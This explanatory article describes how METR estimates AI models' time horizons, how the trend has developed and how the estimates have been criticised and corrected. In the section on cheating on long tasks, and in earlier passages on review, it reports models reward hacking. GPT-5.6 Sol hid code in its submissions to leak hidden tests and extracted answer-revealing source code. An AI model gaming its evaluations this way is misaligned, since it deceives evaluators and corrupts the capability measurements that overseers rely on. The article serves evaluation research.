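# METR's time-horizon estimates for new frontier AI models

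## How METR estimates a model's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025 it has reported many of its results as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for a software task that a given AI model has a 50% chance of completing. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its time horizon at around 2 hours 17 minutes, with success more likely on shorter tasks and less likely on longer ones.

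METR's *Evaluation reports* cover OpenAI and Anthropic models, which METR tested in partnership with those companies, and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it tested without any company's involvement. METR accepts no payment for this work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided model access and free tokens (the units of text developers use to measure usage).

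METR developed the measure because most benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems researchers usually use to compare models, cover a narrow band of difficulty. Early models fail nearly every problem, and later models solve nearly every one, after which scores can barely rise. To compare a 2019 model with a 2025 model, researchers have to judge informally how much harder the newer benchmark is. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, said in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the aim was a single vertical axis for progress over many years. Human working time can serve as that axis because every task takes a person some amount of time, whether two seconds or ten hours.

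When METR published its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, models beat experts on most exam-style questions but could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. METR suggested that this was because AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step. Its data were consistent with this explanation. The models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that take people less than 4 minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about 4 hours.

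Tasks that take equally long can still differ in difficulty. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, suggested to Rein that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same time for people who can do them, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed that the measure leaves this difference out and said this was intentional. Other benchmarks already track how rare the necessary expertise is. Factoring out expertise might bring the measure closer to agency, the capacity to carry a piece of work through, but he called this an open area.

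### The tasks and their human times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind the announcement, assembled 170 tasks from three sources:

- Software atomic actions (SWAA) are 66 single-step items that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One asks which of four files is most likely to have a password in it, and the options include "credentials.txt" and "main.py".
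- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies 97 tasks of between 1 minute and 30 hours in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. A 56-minute example asks for a Python script that converts data from one format to another, where the solver must infer the conversion rules from sample files.
- RE-Bench supplies 7 machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, the solver receives a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words inside it) and has to restore as much of its performance as possible.

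METR wrote the SWAA items because HCAST was too hard for the oldest models; GPT-3 solved none of it. METR did not try the items on any AI model while writing them, so that it could not, even by accident, pick ones that suited a particular model. Code scores the tasks from all three sources. Together, these sources make up TH1, METR's first task suite. METR (2026) expanded it to the 228 tasks of TH1.1 in January 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced TH2 in November.

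Most task lengths come from timed attempts by baseliners, skilled professionals whom METR pays to do the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they work in the same computing environment as the AI agents, with screen and audio recording to prevent cheating, and earn bonuses for finishing and for being faster than other baseliners. METR staff timed the SWAA items in a purpose-built web app because the usual set-up adds seconds of overhead, which is too much for a two-second task. The paper uses more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

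A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because people differ in speed by ratios, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight hours and defines the task length as eight hours. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

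Counting only successes can bias the estimates. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Kwa and colleagues argue that many of these failures had little to do with the task's difficulty. Some baseliners lacked the relevant expertise, and the pay scheme encouraged others to guess quickly or give up and move on. But where people failed because the task was hard, the recorded length is too short, and the time horizons of the best models are underestimated.

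METR had no usable human completion times for 21 HCAST tasks, so researchers estimated their lengths from looser test runs and from similar tasks that baseliners had completed. Such estimates became more common as the suite grew. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share at 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

Baseliners also start each task without prior context. METR once gave contractors several real issues from its own code repository, and they were 5 to 18 times slower than the code's maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The experiment was very small, but it supports reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a freelancer or a new hire, not for someone who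 already knows the project.

### Running a new model

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, METR adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step by step. In the simplest scaffold of the 2025 paper, the model writes one command, the software executes it and returns the output, and the loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold, has the model propose six commands at each step and score them all twice, then executes the one with the best average score.

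According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current estimates, staff first set up access to a new model and try it on a small development set of tasks. They use this set to choose the scaffold, which may be Triframe or a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex, and to fix spurious failures. They then run the model on the larger test set. Keeping the two sets separate prevents them from tuning the scaffold to the test tasks.

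On the test set, the agent makes six independent attempts at each task (the 2025 paper used eight), within limits on tokens and time. METR then reviews the attempts for reward hacking, where a model gets a successful score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, staff flag others by hand, and several human reviewers decide which ones to re-score. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

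The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or tasks need repair, and runs have to start again. METR warns that it lacks the capacity to cover every notable model, so its list is not a complete record of the most capable ones.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Every run ends as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to these results that relates a model's chance of success to task length:

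p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the task length, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 when x is zero. The fit estimates h and β separately for each model. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the logarithms cancel and p is 0.5. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a large β solves nearly all tasks shorter than its time horizon and almost none that are longer, while a small β means a gradual decline.

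The formula comes from item response theory, a set of statistical methods used in psychological and educational testing. The standard version estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the answers alone. METR instead sets each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time a human needs, so a model's ability can be expressed in minutes and hours. Nguyen and Fithian call this anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of the method.

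The best-fitting h and β are those that make the observed pass rates most probable. (A penalty term distorted this step until March 2026, as a METR research note explains.) Tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. METR therefore gives each task in a family of size n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 has a total weight of 4, which is more than a single task but far less than 16 unrelated ones.

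METR calculates the confidence interval by resampling its data at three levels. It draws task families at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then does the same for the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the refitted time horizons gives the interval, which shows how much the estimate depends on the particular tasks in the suite and on luck in the attempts.

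The same curve yields the 80% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 requires β(log h − log t) to equal log 4, because σ(log 4) = 0.8. Solving for t gives:

80% time horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Putting both into the formula gives β = log 4 / log(137/25), or about 0.81. The curve then gives a predicted success rate for any task length, such as about 66% for one-hour tasks and 27% for eight-hour tasks. GPT-5's predicted success rate therefore falls slowly as tasks get longer.

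A model with a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and others never. GPT-5's predicted success rate falls from about 58% to 44% as task length increases from 90 minutes to 3 hours. When METR looked at the individual tasks in that range, GPT-5 solved around a third of them on every attempt, failed around a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest, so running it again can fix only some of the failures.

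### The trend from 2019 to 2025

To estimate the rate of progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the time horizons of 12 frontier models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitted a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, added in a revised version of the paper, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, time horizons double every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), or grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. The method does not use release dates to estimate individual time horizons, so it does not force them to follow an exponential trend.

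METR trusts this slope more than any one model's time horizon because the errors in the time horizons are largely shared across models. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise the estimate for every model tested on it. If all the time horizons are too high by the same factor, the line on the logarithmic plot is too high, but its slope is still correct. Even a tenfold error is only 3.3 doublings, which would shift the date at which models reach a given time horizon by around two years. Errors in the slope can shift that date far more. METR calculates that halving the estimated time horizon of OpenAI's o1 would delay the forecast date for a one-month time horizon by 0.6 years, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

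An outside reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar result after carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope of the trend line. Such an error could arise because stronger baseliners may have taken on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

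### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their own working time is not part of the calculation. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of a model could divide them. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of what came before.

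A time horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. A task that takes a baseliner eight hours may take far less time for an employee who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no scoring code can check, and models do worse on messier tasks even within METR's own suite. The model would also still fail half the time on eight-hour tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's, its 80% time horizon would be under an hour and a half.

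## The estimates for models released in 2025

METR had published reports on individual models since March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude, but each report stood alone. The time-horizon paper gave METR a plot to which it could add new models. METR added o3 in April 2025, a month after the paper came out, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) announced an interactive dashboard with the latest data. METR published full evaluation reports for some releases, such as GPT-5, while for others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, it added a point to the plot and wrote a short post on X.

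The table shows estimates as METR first published them, with the 95% confidence interval for the last two models.

| Model | Developer | Date of estimate (2025) | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16 | 1 h 32 min |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Google | June–August | about 40 min |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 20 | 1 h 50 min |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 6 | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 30 | 1 h 53 min |
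| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 19 | 2 h 42 min (1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | December 19 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min) |

The figures for o3 and Grok 4 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread in which tdo (2025) quoted them when GPT-5 came out. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data.

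METR tested o3 on two versions of its tasks. The updated version gave the figure in the table, which OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) rounds to an hour and a half and warns is not directly comparable with METR's earlier work. The original version gave the 110 minutes in Kwa and colleagues' revised paper. The two figures for o3 differ by as much as those for o3 and Grok 4 in the table.

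### Which models get an estimate

METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the result. Its capacity is limited, so it prioritizes evaluations that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Even a prominent model can wait months for an estimate. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and METR's log first lists an estimate for it on February 3, 2026.

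Delays can arise even when a developer helps. According to METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on November 4, 2025 and the final one on November 7. On November 12, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft two days later. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had seen confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions in response.

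METR added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to the plot on the same day as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. To test an open-weight model, whose developer releases the trained parameters for anyone to run, METR has to find a provider that runs it correctly and reliably and does not store METR's private tasks. Providers can run the same model with different software and settings. If the chosen provider garbles the model's commands or cuts off its output, the resulting failures count against the model, and the estimate is too low.

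The technical set-up can also affect results for closed models. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made METR's scaffold use more tokens per action, so METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then. Tokens beyond the first 5 million improved results only modestly. The scaffold mattered more. The estimated time horizon fell below an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, although METR could not run that scaffold on exactly the same tasks.

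### 2025 against the long-run trend

METR saw early signs that progress was faster than the paper's 207-day doubling time implied. In April, o3 surpassed projections based on earlier trends, and METR wrote in its summer progress report that AI capabilities may have recently advanced faster than the long-term trend.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the long run. But he added that the data also fit a one-time jump with o3, followed by progress closer to the old pace. He had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August, so the year's results led him to expect slower progress than he had before. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI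 research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and predicted doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years.

The later models in the table did not settle which reading was right. The doubling time for the time horizon is 197 days from o3 to GPT-5, which is close to the long-run trend, and 266 days from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it is 134 days. The choice of endpoint can therefore change the apparent speed of progress by a factor of two.

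In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported a sixfold increase in time horizon over nine months, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months. This figure depends on the same choice of best model. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the best model, the increase would be only about threefold.

Opus 4.5's own result does not distinguish the fast trend from the slow one either. If time horizons had doubled every 207 days after o3, a model released at the same time as Opus 4.5 would have had a time horizon of about 3 hours 13 minutes. With the four-month doubling time that METR's original paper discussed for more recent models, it would have been about 5 hours 25 minutes. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval for Opus 4.5. METR likewise found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon fell between the predictions of the two trends and was consistent with either.

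Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than these intervals suggest, because many errors affect all models alike. When METR removed seven tasks it had identified as problematic, the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's rose by the same proportion. Errors from reward hacking are less likely to cancel out, because some models cheat more than others. METR reviewed 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's attempts and re-scored 14 as failures because the model had cheated. Re-scoring them lowered the estimate by about an hour, from 3 hours 48 minutes.

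For its risk assessment, METR projected OpenAI's models forward at many plausible growth rates and took the 97.5th percentile of the results, so it did not have to decide between the trends. It also started the projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had a similarly capable model in internal use before the release. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The projection assumed that no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend.

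### Why the interval for Opus 4.5 is so wide

METR's confidence intervals had historically extended about a factor of two from the estimate in each direction. For Opus 4.5, the estimate is 2.7 times the lower end, and the upper end is 4.2 times the estimate.

The upper end is so high because TH1 had few long tasks. METR counted only 14 that took people eight hours or longer, and Opus 4.5 did relatively well on long tasks. When one of the random redraws used to compute the interval omits most of the long tasks that Opus 4.5 failed, few failures remain to lower the curve, and the fitted time horizon can reach 20 hours. The lower end is better constrained because there are more short tasks.

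Opus 4.5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, which widens the interval further. Its 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as GPT-5's, although its 50% time horizon was much longer. Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% time horizons imply a slope β of about 0.58, compared with 0.81 for GPT-5. On such a flat curve, a small change in the success rate moves the 50% point a long way. If a different draw of tasks raised a model's success rate at its original 50% time horizon to 60% and left the slope unchanged, the 50% time horizon would double for Opus 4.5 but rise by only about 65% for GPT-5.

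METR did not think the upper end reflected what Opus 4.5 could do, and said it would be surprised if the true time horizon exceeded 20 hours. In the January 2026 note, one of the original paper's main authors said they had no idea whether it was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and advised against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) explains that METR was already building longer tasks because frontier models could complete many of the existing ones.

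### The gaming objection

The Opus 4.5 estimate prompted a LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, which argues that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025, the best models' time horizons moved through the one-to-four-hour range, and only 14 tasks in TH1 had estimated lengths in that range. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably raise a model's time horizon.

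The topics of these tasks are also public, since the paper on HCAST describes each one. Most of the tasks that take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering problems. A developer could create synthetic training data on these topics or pay a vendor for similar problems. The post does not claim that any developer has done this to improve its place on the plot. Developers have other reasons to train models in these skills, and OpenAI has openly done so for its Codex models. The post therefore expresses doubt that gains on the plot will carry over to other kinds of work.

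METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long. It solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, and those failures lowered the whole curve. The six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post speculates that Anthropic had avoided training the model in hacking skills because they are dangerous. If so, that safety precaution made the model appear less capable overall.

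The post also suggests that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. It calculates time horizons from each model's overall score and the distribution of task lengths, with β fixed at 0.7 and no information about which tasks the model had solved. The results still followed a straight line on a logarithmic plot. A commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5, so a rise of nine percentage points corresponded to a threefold increase in time horizon.

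A METR employee, speaking personally, replied by fitting a different curve to the same data. The trend was still exponential, though some fits were poor and the error bars became very large. Another commenter estimated success rates from tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The METR employee said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores have risen at a roughly steady rate. METR chose the spread of tasks, but the steady rise in scores is a finding about AI progress. If models had stopped improving for a year, the plot would have gone flat whichever curve METR used. After these replies, the post's author leaned toward thinking that the choice of curve did not matter, but still saw the match between task topics and developers' priorities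 as a problem.

METR's staff conceded much of this remaining point. One of the original paper's main authors replied that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of a list of reasons people overrate time horizons. The January 2026 note adds that developers can train models on any automatically scored task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard.

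METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max outside the suite on two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and scored the results by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had, although it got further in one attempt. This fits METR's estimate of a modest improvement, but projects that both models fail provide little evidence about their abilities on tasks of one to four hours.

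Training on the suite's topics could distort the trend more than an error that affects every model equally, because it would raise recent time horizons more than old ones. Suppose it doubled the time horizon of Opus 4.5. Time horizons doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, so removing one doubling would lengthen the average doubling time by only about 8%. They doubled fewer than two times between o3 and Opus 4.5, so the same correction would lengthen the doubling time for that period from 134 days to about 340. The objection therefore weakens rankings of individual models and the case for an acceleration in 2025 much more than it weakens the six-year trend.

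## The enlarged task suite of 2026 and the limits of its precision

METR (2026) explained in a progress report that it needed longer tasks as models improved, because the tasks that determined its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The revisions and removals mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking.

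The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31, one fewer than in TH1, and estimated the rest.

METR also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's time horizon differed by at most three minutes between the two. Most of the changes in the table below therefore come from the tasks and from random variation between runs.

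| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The larger suite also narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end was now 2.3 times the estimate.

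### How much of the faster trend comes from the tasks

TH1.1 lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days).

Part of the speed-up was already visible on the old tasks (TH1). Time horizons on those tasks doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, or 1.9 times a year. Counting only from 2023 raises the rate to 2.2 doublings a year, and switching to the new tasks (TH1.1) raises it to 2.8. By this measure, more recent models account for a little over a third of the increase and the change of suite for the rest. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead gives doubling times of 109 days on TH1 and 89 days on TH1.1, and recent models then account for about two thirds of the increase.

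The split is approximate because the two lines are based on somewhat different sets of models. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had tested on TH1. Some were no longer available, others had been far from the frontier at release, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. When METR combined the old estimates for those three with the new ones for later models, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

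METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The 131-day figure lies within TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas most of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1.

### From GPT-5.2 to Claude Mythos Preview

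METR added GPT-5.2 to the plot on February 4, 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on February 20. It added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on May 8.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's corrected estimate of its time horizon was about 12 hours, more than twice the estimate for Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. TH1.1 had narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, as METR intended, but within a month Opus 4.6 had an interval wider than Opus 4.5's original one.

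In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, gave more weight to the individual results than to the 12-hour estimate, which she did not take literally. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a time horizon of 24 hours. After Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

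According to Smith on the website gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring, less than half that of Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was too long for the suite to measure.

### Saturation and the 16-hour limit

By early 2026, TH1.1 too was approaching saturation, meaning that models solve so many of a suite's tasks that it can no longer distinguish between them. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide for the same reasons as the interval for Opus 4.5. Each model failed few long tasks, so there are few results to lower its curve at those lengths, and the curve is flat.

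TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, so it comes from extending the curve beyond the data. If the curve kept the same slope but predicted 70% success on 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the time horizon would be about 50 hours.

When METR added Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its page: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. With so few, solving one more changes the success rate in this range by 20 percentage points. METR therefore stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours. It could still conclude that Mythos Preview was very capable, but could no longer tell how far the model was ahead of others.

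Longer tasks might not fully solve the problem. Cotra argues that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, whereas a team can split up a month of software work. A model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle much larger projects by delegating pieces to copies of itself. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project well enough might take two months. But the possibility makes it less clear what a time horizon of several weeks means.

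### The regularization mistake

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The correction lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6, first published on February 20, from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

The cause was regularization, a penalty that statisticians often add to a fit to discourage extreme values. METR's software looked for the time horizon and slope β that maximized

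C · (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve matches the observed successes and failures. C was set to 10, which left the penalty strong enough to matter. Since a larger β costs more, every fitted curve came out flatter than the data warranted.

A flatter curve still has to match a model's overall success rate, so it pivots around the middle of the data. This moves the 50% point further right for a strong model, where it already lies to the right of most tasks, and further left for a weak model, where it lies to the left of most tasks. The penalty therefore raised the time horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. METR found that removing it reduced recent time horizons by up to 20% but raised the 80% time horizons, which the penalty had generally lowered.

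METR fixed the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction was small compared with the confidence intervals, but it was largest for the estimates of the strongest models, which people use to judge whether progress is speeding up.

### Other ways to analyze the same results

On March 20, METR published a research note that tested whether other analysis choices mattered as much. The note focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest time horizon of any model and so was the most sensitive to such choices.

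The logistic curve depends heavily on results from very easy tasks. For a model with a 12-hour time horizon, a slope of 1 implies about one failure in 720 attempts at one-minute tasks, while a slope of 0.6, close to the fitted value for Opus 4.6, implies about one in 50. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a few such failures are nearly impossible under the steeper curve, so the fitted curve is flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

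METR showed how strong this effect is by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the results, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. METR describes a related problem in a separate note. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% time horizon. METR's staff thought a more flexible curve would be better, but had wanted a method that was easy to understand.

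In the March note, METR tried about ten alternatives, including simple rolling averages and curves that allow for occasional careless failures. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the time horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% time horizon by up to 100%. METR then compared how well the methods predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes, so the 12-hour figure looks more like the high end of the reasonable estimates than the middle.

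About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so developers could train on them. Removing these tasks changes most time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% on one and 100% on the others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR regards the scores as legitimate. If they are, the drop shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate.

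The human times are also noisy. METR calculated that 80% of individual baseliner times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the time horizons of models that solve them. As a rough check, METR capped task lengths at eight hours. Recent time horizons fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths cannot explain these long time horizons.

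METR also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the task lengths, recording how the time horizons changed, and extending the pattern backward to estimate the horizons with no noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. The noise made little difference to the time horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

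| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

All of these figures are lower than METR's estimate but within the original confidence interval, though the last is almost at its lower end. The reductions overlap, so they can't be added up. Once the noise correction is applied, for example, using the same slope for all models changes the result by only a few minutes. METR still considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices.

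### Cheating on long tasks

Reward hacking adds uncertainty that the intervals do not cover, because METR has to decide how to count it. METR normally counts a detected cheat as a failure. This rule mattered little while cheating was rare, but Smith reported that GPT-5.4's time horizon would rise from 5.7 to about 13 hours if METR counted the model's cheating attempts as successes.

The problem was much worse for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated. The estimated time horizon is about 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

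METR also tried discarding the attempts in which the model cheated. This removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures has the clearest rationale, since the model did not do the task as intended, but it does not show whether the model could have done the task without cheating. METR also thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat.

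Other developers' models had the same problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If reviewers miss cheating at this rate near the end of the suite, where a few tasks determine the result, the time horizon can change considerably.

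### Equal multiples are not equal steps

On METR's logarithmic plot, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two rises represent similar gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI increases linearly with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data, and fitted it to the results of 26 models on TH1.1.

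The spline is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks are about equally hard for AI. A slight improvement in capability can therefore take a model from solving half of the 3-minute tasks to solving half of the 30-minute ones, while moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

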